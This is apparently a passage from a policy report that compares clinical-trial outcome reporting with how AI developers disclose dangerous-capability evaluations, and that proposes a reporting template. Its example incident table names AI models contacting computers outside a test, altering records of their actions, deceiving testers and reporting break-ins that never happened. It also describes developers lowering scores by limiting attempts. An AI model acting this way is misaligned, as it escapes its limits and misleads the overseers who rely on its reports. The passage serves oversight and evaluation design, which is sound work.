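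The editors of *Annals* objected to the project's approach, arguing that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, that registrations are often vague or out of date, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right about the registrations. For one *Annals* trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. But the editors' first point does not answer the criticism, because CONSORT allows researchers to change a planned outcome as long as they tell readers.

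The *New England Journal* also disputed the team's assessment of a hepatitis trial. The trial's researchers had planned to report how many patients were free of the virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors pointed to a different outcome, a result from the fourth week of treatment. Even experts can make this mistake when they check by hand, which is why the form needs a separate field for the time point.

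Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusions. They cite a systematic review that included eight studies on the effect of switching, which favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2026 literature review, describes a similar pattern in stroke trials, where negative findings tended to go with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones. An edit history alone cannot reveal such a pattern, because it shows that the company removed the 12-week outcome but not what the result was.

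Checking is becoming much cheaper. Ying and colleagues used language models to compare the two versions of each record, at a cost of $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. The models correctly identified 96% of the missing outcomes and 98% of the added ones. The library or a journal could run this check on every trial, but a person would still have to decide whether each change was justified, because the method ignores when the sponsor made it.

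Checking a trial's edit history doesn't work if the history starts too late. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, a study of trials in leading journals, found that 20 of the 31 trials registered before recruitment had a major change to their records, compared with 11 of the 118 registered afterwards. The late registrants had less time to make changes on the record and may have settled their outcomes before they registered, so they were not necessarily more faithful to their plans.

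### The test for results just past 0.05

Researchers can use posted p-values to look for selective reporting without knowing what any particular sponsor planned. They usually begin by converting each p-value to a z-score, roughly the size of the observed difference divided by its standard error. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96, and smaller p-values correspond to higher scores. Because drugs differ in how well they work and trials differ in size, honestly reported results should be spread smoothly across the scale, and a score of 2.0 should not be much more likely than one of 1.9.

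Sponsors, however, have a strong reason to prefer a z-score of 2.0. Some may p-hack, trying different analyses until one passes the significance threshold of 1.96, and others may leave out results that fall short. Either practice would produce too many results just above the threshold relative to the number just below it.

*Analysis of indications for selectively missing results in comparative registry-based studies* gives a small example from published studies that used patient databases. Thirteen results had z-scores within 0.2 of the significance threshold, and only two of them were non-significant. If results were equally likely to fall on either side, two or fewer would be non-significant about 1% of the time.

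Researchers have found such clustering in many journals. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used software to collect p-values from articles and concluded that p-hacking was widespread, though its effect seemed weak compared with the real effects being measured. *Treatment allocation in ophthalmological randomised-control trials (TAO-RCT)* found clusters around 0.05, 0.001 and 0.0001 among 711 p-values from trials of eye treatments published in 2022. Rounding may partly explain the clusters at the two smaller values, because authors often write "p < 0.001" instead of an exact number.

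### P-values posted on ClinicalTrials.gov

In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) applied the test to 12,621 p-values for primary outcomes, posted for 4,977 drug trials by August 2019. They found no spike just past the 0.05 threshold. The posted results therefore look more natural than those in many journals, perhaps because no editor selected them for significance. But they did not compare the same trials in the registry and in journals, so they could not tell how much of the difference was due to the form.

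Phase 2 trials give an early indication of whether a drug works, usually in a small group, and larger phase 3 trials provide the main evidence for approval. The one irregularity found was in phase 3 trials by companies outside the ten largest, where the number of results jumped at the significance threshold and stayed high beyond it. This suggests that some of these companies withheld results that were not significant. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, showed no such jump.

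The share of significant results also rose from 45.7% in phase 2 to 70.6% in phase 3 in industry trials, but stayed at about 35% in trials by universities, government agencies and other non-industry sponsors. An increase like this can happen without misreporting, because companies tend to drop drugs that do badly in phase 2. Suppose 45 of 100 drugs have a significant phase 2 result, and companies continue with 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Then 27 successful drugs and 11 others enter phase 3. If each drug repeats its earlier result, 27 of the 38 phase 3 trials (71%) are significant.

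Adda and colleagues estimated the effect of this selection by matching phase 2 trials to later phase 3 trials of the same drug for the same condition. They calculated how the chance of continuing to phase 3 depended on the phase 2 result, then used that relationship to predict the share of significant results in phase 3.

| Sponsor | Rise in significant results from phase 2 to phase 3 | Explained by selective continuation | Unexplained |
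|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 18.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 7.4 points | 18.4 points |

For the largest companies, the unexplained part is small enough to be due to chance. Smaller companies were more likely to continue with a drug after a weak phase 2 result, perhaps because they had few others to develop. That should have led to more failures in phase 3, but they reported surprisingly few.

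The prediction assumes that a drug will, on average, get the same z-score in phase 3 as in a similar phase 2 trial. This is doubtful, because a real effect produces a higher score in a larger trial. An effect that gives a score of 1.5 with 100 participants would give about 3.0 with 400. Larger phase 3 trials could therefore account for some of the unexplained successes. Luck has the opposite effect, since some drugs continue only because chance made their phase 2 results look better than the drugs really are. Neither problem obviously explains why small companies differ so much from large ones.

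Small companies may also be less likely to file unfavourable results. Adda and colleagues mention separate evidence that larger sponsors comply better with the reporting requirement.

The test can also miss major kinds of selective reporting. The invented company's 8-week result has a p-value of 0.01, or a z-score of about 2.6, which is far from the significance threshold. If the company edited the record to make this its primary outcome, the result would look like an honestly reported success. A smooth distribution is good evidence that sponsors are not nudging p-values from 0.06 to 0.04, but it reveals little about whether they switch outcomes, leave out participants or hide side effects. The test also excludes trials that post an estimate of the effect without a p-value.

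Data-entry errors can also create a false alarm. Colgate-Palmolive entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, almost certainly meaning "0.05 or less". Adda and colleagues removed them because they would have produced a large spike at 0.05.

### Late registration and the jump at 0.05

In newer data, the irregularity depends on when a trial was registered. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) analysed 10,120 p-values for primary outcomes, posted by February 2023. The distribution of p-values jumped at 0.05 for trials registered after their start date, but not for those registered on time. The difference persisted when they compared trials by the same sponsor, so differences in how careful sponsors are do not fully explain it.

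This supports requiring registration before a trial starts, without the 21-day grace period that US law allows. But sponsors chose when to register, so Decker and Ottaviani cannot prove that early registration caused the difference. They also note that in economics experiments, registration alone did not reduce signs of p-hacking, while a complete analysis plan did. ClinicalTrials.gov does not require sponsors to submit an analysis plan until they submit results.

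### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

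One explanation is that researchers could no longer pick their best result and call it the primary outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had presented those as the main findings, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

But other things also changed around 2000. Routine heart care had improved, so new treatments had less room to add a benefit. The institute became more involved in designing the trials, and journals adopted stricter reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge they cannot show that registration caused the decline.

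The type of outcome also changed, though this does not account for the decline. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. But the success rate fell even among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list that measured deaths, heart attacks or similar events, from seven of 14 before 2000 to one of 21 afterwards.

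The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that registration caused the change. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had begun before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, some as early as 1991. Registration could still have stopped those researchers from changing their outcome at the end of the trial, but they had chosen it years before they publicly registered the trial.

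## What AI developers now publish about dangerous capabilities

AI developers usually describe their dangerous-capability evaluations in a system card, model card or model report published with a new model. They began publishing these voluntarily, but California now requires the largest developers to publish at least a summary, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union asks for one in a voluntary code. None of the three gives developers a table to fill in for the public, so they can choose which numbers to include and can comply with a few paragraphs of prose.

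### California's transparency reports

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

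Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must add "summaries" of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and any other steps they took under their own safety frameworks. The law does not specify what a summary must contain. A developer must list the languages its model supports but need not state how many tasks it tested the model on, how many attempts the model had, or whether the model's safeguards were on. In the law's preamble, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the binding text only encourages developers to follow industry best practice.

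A developer also has some control over which assessments it must summarise. The requirement covers those conducted under its safety framework, which the developer writes itself. It can leave out a test it ran for other reasons, much as a drug company can leave out an exploratory outcome. The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the requirement further, to risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, this could exclude a test of how much a model helps a human hacker.

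A developer need not publish a report on a model it keeps for its own use, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to others. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to a California State Assembly analysis. American drug law had a similar gap before the Final Rule, when there could be no public results for a drug that never reached the market.

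In other respects the California law is stricter than the Final Rule. The summary is due by the day of release, while a drug company generally has a year to post its results. If a large developer materially changes its safety framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A trial's sponsor can change a registered outcome without giving a reason. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

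It is unclear whether developers comply with the rule on framework changes. Judging by its full title, *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure undisclosed changes. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The Assembly's analysis lists this exception among the late amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

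### New York, federal law and the European code

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The original did not require a transparency report, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act copies California's requirement, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required reports as identical.

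New York may still go further. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. If that power extends to the contents of a summary, the office could specify fields, just as HHS took nine years to turn the brief 2007 statute on trial results into a detailed regulation.

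Congress could override both state laws, and it was already debating whether to do so when New York acted (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). One option was to adopt California's approach nationally, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". In the summer of 2026, Pozza and colleagues still expected New York's law to take effect on schedule.

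The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice or in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety and Security* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. A developer that signs it sends the Commission's AI Office a detailed Model Report, and publishes a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary describes the results at a high level and may omit sensitive security and commercial information.

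This resembles medicine before companies had to post results, when regulators received the full study report and the public mostly saw what the company chose to publish. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* includes a form with set fields, but the form is for general technical documentation. Documentation of systemic risks is left to the code's safety and security chapter.

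### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, covering the kind of detail that the laws leave out. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They cited the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) as a warning of what can happen when a company obscures safety evidence.

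The criteria cover how the developer built and scored the test, which version of the model it used, and which safeguards were active. They also cover elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it tools, better instructions or more time. A developer should report how many times it ran the test, how uncertain the score is, how human experts performed, and what score would have changed its conclusion. For each criterion, a developer earns a full point, half a point or nothing. Information in a separate document does not count, because readers should find the evidence in one place.

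STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a poor test if it described the test honestly. If a detail would help someone build a weapon, the developer can show it to an independent body instead of publishing it, and then publish that body's statement. ClinicalTrials.gov has no equivalent for redacted protocols.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), some of the same researchers then applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts usually scored each test separately and settled disagreements with the third author, and the team invited the companies to comment before finalising the scores.

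Of the 23 criteria that the analysis summarised, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met fully by at least one. The reporting on individual tests was much less complete. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test, but 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19. All three reports included versions of the same virology test. Google's was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for it, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two gave.

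That omission made Google's results hard to interpret. The report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its performance was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts on six tests, the model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test.

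No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without such a statement, a developer can decide which scores count as dangerous after seeing the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both had thresholds of some kind, and Anthropic published them for individual tests, but readers could not tell how the developer would have combined the results if the model had scored higher. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but recommend publishing an indicative set of warning results in advance, which the developer could later revise.

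The audit covers three old reports in one area of risk and suggests that reporting was becoming more detailed. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI developers, includes notes on company disclosures that support this impression for at least one company. That company's system card described 23 private hacking challenges, simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, and the tools available to the model.

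### Wider audits of AI reporting

Developers report much more about what their models can do than about the risks. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently scored each of 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twelve companies published results on their models' capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders enough information to repeat a risk evaluation. Seven disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable or take extra precautions.

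The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the index, which replaced many of its indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Six companies did not submit their own reports, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. But some companies had clearly stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with the questions used to test it. A model that has already seen the answers will score too high. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this would make the model look more dangerous than it is, so the omission is unlikely to be an attempt to hide a risk, but it leaves readers unsure what the score means.

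*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, examined whether anyone could repeat published tests. It gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, benchmark and scoring method. Of the 50,461 resulting combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed to rerun the test. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the setting that controls randomness from 93.9%. For tests with multi-step tasks, every result lacked a description of the plan and limits the testers had set.

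The gap was widest when developers reported on their own models. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside group, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside groups' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures may exaggerate the problem because the database draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so a setting described in a long system card could count as missing if nobody had copied it into the database. In addition, most of the results concern general rather than dangerous abilities.

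Outside checks were rare, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Chance could explain some of these differences, because the 5% cut-off does not account for random variation. None of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a plan registered in advance. Plans may still have existed, but without a link readers cannot check whether testers changed their methods after seeing the results.

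The most recent reviews suggest that developers are publishing more without necessarily committing to more. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks, but criticises the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), an analysis published on the author's own website, argues that system cards have become part of how developers publicly account for a model, even when the evidence that matters most to a decision stays inside the company.

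### How test conditions change a score

The same model can get very different scores on what appears to be the same test. Reed and colleagues give the example of the virology test, in which a model must find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and disclosed this in its report. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and used it to test the same models.

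The table compares the two sets of scores.

| Model | One correct answer | All correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

o3 seemed no more capable than its predecessor, o1, on the easier virology test, but scored nine percentage points higher on the harder one. Scores on the easier test may have been near the ceiling, leaving little room for a better model to improve. The questions also differed slightly, so the answer format may not explain the whole change. SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but readers who saw only the easier test's results could have concluded that the risk had not grown.

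Elicitation can change a score too. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others, which found that techniques such as training a model to use tools could each raise its scores enough to rival those of much larger models. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test's standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for it. The adapted setup gives a better idea of what the model can do when somebody has prepared the test to suit it, while the standard setup is better for comparing it with other models. A developer advertising the model would prefer to quote 100%, but if the test measured a dangerous ability, a developer arguing that the model was safe would prefer 70%. Either number would be accurate, but it could mislead if the summary didn't describe the setup.

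Test conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. For example, a model might break into a simulated company network in every completed run of a test, but with its safeguards off, nobody defending the network, and extra access at the start because of a setup error.

Each condition affects a different conclusion. A test with the safeguards off shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them, but not what an ordinary user could get. A network without defenders is easier to attack than one whose staff are watching for intruders. The setup error is the hardest to allow for, because a reader cannot tell how the model would have done without the extra access. A success rate that counts only completed runs is like a trial result that counts only the participants who finished, so readers need to know how many runs the testers started and why any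 ended early.

Under California's law, a developer summarising such a test would not have to state any of these conditions unless leaving them out made the summary materially misleading.

### Evidence of selective reporting

The best-known evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, where developers want high scores. Visitors to the website compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large developers had been able to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

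This works even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a random error of 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points above the model's true level on average. A drug company that tests 24 versions of a blood-pressure outcome and registers none of them creates the same problem, except that the AI developer picks among models instead of measurements.

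LMArena, which ran the site, disputed the study. It said that the process was not unfair just because one developer submitted more models than another, and that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could use them. It was more receptive to a proposal to change how often each model appears in comparisons. Several of the researchers behind the study worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Earlier in 2025, LMArena had tightened its rules after Meta promoted the score of a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

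McCaslin and colleagues cite the study as a warning that similar problems could arise in safety testing. There, however, a developer usually wants a low score, so it would have to make the model look weak instead. It could test only with the safeguards on, which hides what the model could do once somebody gets around them. This does not always lower the score, because OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them in two chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training used to remove safeguards can also make a model less capable, and they recommend testing both versions.

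Limiting the number of attempts is a simpler way to get a low score. If a model solves a task in 20% of runs, a developer that allows one run will most likely report a failure. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. For a task such as breaking into a network, where an attacker can keep trying, the 89% figure may be more relevant. The developer can report either figure truthfully. It could also give the model fewer tools or less time, and readers would not know unless it described the elicitation.

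The audits show which details are missing, but not that any developer left them out to hide a danger. Developers may omit details because they are short of time, want to protect commercial secrets, or worry about helping attackers. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers may also withhold results on risks because publishing them could expose a company to lawsuits, while results on capabilities help it sell the model. The auditors had only public documents, unlike the researchers who obtained drug companies' internal reports.

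Outside testers can provide a partial check. SecureBio, which also assesses models for developers, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that its findings aren't taken out of context. It publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind. California's law requires a large developer to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but not to disclose whether it can delay or veto what they publish. A drug company must disclose at least part of this information about its investigators.

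## Which fields a dangerous-capability summary could borrow

Most of the tables on ClinicalTrials.gov have a counterpart in AI testing. A run (one attempt by a model at one test task) corresponds to a participant, and the developer corresponds to the sponsor. Developers can leave out inconvenient runs, pick a metric after seeing the scores, or dismiss alarming behaviour as a glitch. A short form could make each of these practices harder without telling developers which tests to run.

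Researchers have already adapted some medical standards to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the CONSORT checklist, including the version of the algorithm. But CONSORT-AI is for trials of medical AI and assumes that the product doesn't change during the trial. STREAM, the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues for chemical and biological tests, is the closest thing to a form for dangerous capabilities. It cites CONSORT as a precedent and includes a three-page template. STREAM covers test conditions and the interpretation of scores well, but none of its 28 criteria requires a list of incidents during testing or a count of excluded runs in which the numbers for each reason add up to the total.

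The table sets out a fuller template. "New" marks the parts constructed here from the medical form, which nobody has tried out.

| Trial field | Field in an AI summary | Selective reporting it makes harder | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | Runs planned, started, completed and excluded, with reasons that add up | Dropping inconvenient runs | New |
| Baseline characteristics | Model version, tools, safeguards on or off, budget per run | Testing a weakened model without saying so | STREAM |
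| Outcome measures | Metric and danger threshold fixed before testing, with a row for each planned metric | Switching metrics or moving the threshold | Thresholds from STREAM, compulsory rows new |
| Adverse events | Every severe incident, and lesser ones above one stated threshold | Leaving out bad behaviour or explaining it away | New |
| Protocol and analysis plan | Dated test plan, log of changes, marked redactions | Presenting a later choice as the original plan | Existing proposals |
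| Agreements with investigators | Restrictions on outside evaluators | Silencing people who could correct the summary | New |

Developers may not want another form, but testing software could fill in much of the run table from its logs. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists filled in by hand duplicate work and have not caught on, so their system collects published information automatically and does not penalise blanks. The median benchmark in their system had 10.7% of its documentation, which illustrates the weakness of voluntary fields. Sponsors of medical trials filled in compulsory fields much more reliably than optional ones.

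### A count of runs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks without human help. It builds 50 simulated networks and plans ten runs against each, or 500 in all. Before testing, it sets a danger threshold of 20 percent. It then fills in the run table.

| Run flow | Runs |
|---|---:|
| Planned | 500 |
| Started | 480 |
| Completed | 441 |
| Excluded (started minus completed) | 39 |
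| Reason: tool failure | 21 |
| Reason: refusal by the model | 12 |
| Reason: budget exhausted | 6 |

The model broke in during 63 of the completed runs. A single-number summary would probably give the rate among completed runs, which is well below the threshold. The run table shows how much that rate depends on the exclusions.

| Treatment of the 39 excluded runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
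| Leave them out | 63 ÷ 441 | 14.3% |
| Count them all as failures | 63 ÷ 480 | 13.1% |
| Count them all as successes | 102 ÷ 480 | 21.3% |

The excluded runs could therefore change the verdict, but only if the model would have succeeded in at least 33 of the 39, enough to reach 20% of the runs started. If those runs resembled the others, it would have succeeded in about six.

They may not resemble the others. If tools tend to fail late in a run, for example, the failures will mostly interrupt runs in which the model had already got deep into the target. The reasons help readers judge how much to worry, because each calls for different treatment:

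- **Budget exhausted.** The budget is part of the test, so a model that uses it up without breaking in has failed. These six runs should not have been exclusions at all.
- **Refusal.** For an ordinary user, a refusal is a failure. For someone who knows how to get around refusals, the result is unknown, and the developer would need to repeat the runs with the refusals disabled.
- **Tool failure.** The developer can fix the tool and repeat all 21 runs. It should report the repeats separately, so that it cannot quietly replace a success with a failure.

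If the six budget failures count as failures and the other 33 excluded runs as successes, the model succeeds in 96 of 480 runs, or exactly 20%. The verdict then depends on whether "a threshold of 20 percent" means at least 20% or more than 20%, and the test plan should specify which in advance. Official explanations of the 5% rule for adverse events have the same ambiguity.

The number of planned runs is also useful, because a developer that watches the success rate during testing could stop while the rate is still below the threshold. Here, 20 planned runs never started, and the developer would have to give a reason, such as the release date arriving. If those runs and all the excluded ones had succeeded, the rate would have been 122 out of 500, or 24.4%.

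Checking that the counts add up cannot catch a false label, so the developer could still record a refusal as a tool failure. The check also needs a definition of "completed", which HHS did not define for clinical trials. A run could count as completed when the model breaks in or declares that it has finished. Outsiders with access to the logs could then check the number of completed runs.

### The model and the test conditions

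The counterpart of a trial's baseline table shows what kind of model took part and what it had to work with.

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Identical to the released model |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals on, content filter off |
| Tools | Command line and network scanner, no internet access |
| Budget per run | Four hours or 2 million tokens (word fragments), whichever runs out first |
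| Runs per target | Ten planned |

These entries make it harder to get a low score by weakening the model without disclosing it. Each safeguard needs its own entry, because "safeguards on" could describe a model with one safeguard or five. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether they tested the version they released and, if not, to estimate the difference in capability. They also recommend disclosing the limits on time and computing, and how much refusals affected the test.

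STREAM gives an invented example of how much test conditions can change a score. A model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra scaffolding, which is software that helps it plan and use tools. With a larger budget as well, and counting the best of five attempts, it scores 63.7%. A developer with a threshold of 60% could place the same model above or below it by choosing the conditions.

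The table of conditions does not prevent that choice, just as the Final Rule does not tell sponsors how to design a trial, but it lets readers compare the test conditions with those of a realistic attacker. If a criminal group could afford ten times the budget, the six runs that ran out of money or time deserve more attention. The developer could repeat a sample of runs with a larger budget to find out how much the budget matters.

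### A metric and threshold fixed in advance

A threshold alone is not enough, because a developer can calculate a success rate in several ways. The 63 successes could have come from as few as seven targets, if the model broke into six of them every time and the seventh three times, or from all 50. The share of targets that the model broke into at least once could therefore be anything from 14% to 100%, with the same success rate per run.

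The developer must choose between these measures before testing, and then complete a row for each one it planned.

| Planned measure | Type | Danger threshold | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Share of started runs in which the model breaks in | Primary | 20% or more | 13.1% (63 of 480) |
| Share of targets it breaks into at least once | Secondary | 50% or more | 38% (19 of 50) |
| Share of runs in which it breaks in despite active defenders | Secondary | 10% or more | No result (0 runs) |

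The last row shows the benefit of copying the planned measures into the results form. The developer planned to test the model against defenders but did not. The developer could leave this out of a prose summary, but in the table it has to enter zero and give a reason, as a sponsor must for an outcome with no data.

The primary result also needs a range, because it varies from 13.1% to 21.3% depending on how exclusions are treated. Chance adds more uncertainty. If every run is independent, the 95% confidence interval for the completed runs is about 11% to 18%. The correct interval is probably wider, because ten runs against the same target tend to succeed or fail together.

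If the range includes the threshold, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed until it has repeated the excluded runs. Ideally, the plan would already say so. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) applies similar reasoning to studies of uplift, which measure how much an AI model helps people do something harmful. It argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should plan their samples to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

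Some tests support a conclusion in only one direction. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish scores that "rule out" a capability from scores that "rule in" one. In their example, a model that scores below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skills, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has them. They want developers to say whether they set these score ranges before or after running the test. A developer that uses several tests can set a combined rule, such as treating the model as higher-risk if it meets three of five listed conditions.

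Published thresholds seem to be rare. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but a review of 29 case studies from the program found that readers could work out the decision rule in three, and only one gave an explicit number. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding appeal for a tool that records thresholds in advance, describes the review. The reviewer hopes to sell the tool, but also published the assessment of each case so others can check it.

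Developers use different tasks, so their tables would not be comparable with each other. A 13% success rate against one developer's targets might indicate more skill than 30% against another's, and a common form could make the numbers look more comparable than they are. Trials of different drugs also use different outcomes, but their tables are still useful because each drug has a comparison group in the same trial. An AI developer can similarly run its previous model on the same targets under the same conditions. If the old model broke in during 38 of 480 runs, or 7.9%, readers would learn that the new one is considerably better at breaking in, without needing other developers' results.

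McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with the last one can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which every new model looks only slightly riskier than its predecessor while the absolute risk becomes serious. Comparing each model with human experts as well would help.

Where developers do share a test, they can standardise part of it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. Testers may still need different prompts to see each model at its best, since a prompt that suits one model may show little about another.

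### Incidents during testing

A success rate covers only what the developer set out to measure. During the same runs, the model might also attack a computer outside the test or tamper with the record of what it did. These incidents correspond to adverse events in a clinical trial, and the template divides them the same way. The developer lists every severe incident, even if it happened once, and lists less severe ones if their frequency exceeds a single stated threshold.

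"Severe" needs a fixed definition, or a developer could move an awkward incident into the lesser category. A reasonable definition would include attempts to leave the test environment, attacks on real systems, interference with monitoring, and deliberate deception of the testers. The developer in the example chose a 1% threshold for everything else.

| Incident | Class | Runs affected | Runs checked |
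|---|---|---:|---:|
| Contacted a computer outside the test | Severe | 2 | 480 |
| Altered the record of its own actions | Severe | 0 | 480 |
| Planned to deceive the testers | Severe | 0 | 60 |
| Reported a break-in that had not happened | Lesser | 31 | 480 |
| Used a forbidden tool | Lesser | 9 | 480 |
| Any lesser incident, whether or not listed | Lesser | 47 | 480 |

The table covers all 480 started runs, including the 39 that the developer excluded from the success rate. Otherwise the table could omit a run as a "tool failure" when the model had broken the tool on purpose.

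The table includes the zeros because, if a summary does not mention tampering with records, readers cannot tell whether the developer looked for it. Journal articles on knee trials left the same doubt about deaths. The last column shows how thoroughly the developer looked. Software searched every run for altered records, but people read only 60 transcripts for signs of deception.

The final row limits the splitting of incidents into small categories. The two listed kinds of lesser incident together affected at most 40 runs, so at least seven runs had only lesser incidents of other kinds, which fell below the threshold. HHS dropped similar totals as too burdensome, but a developer could calculate this one automatically if it already labels incidents by run.

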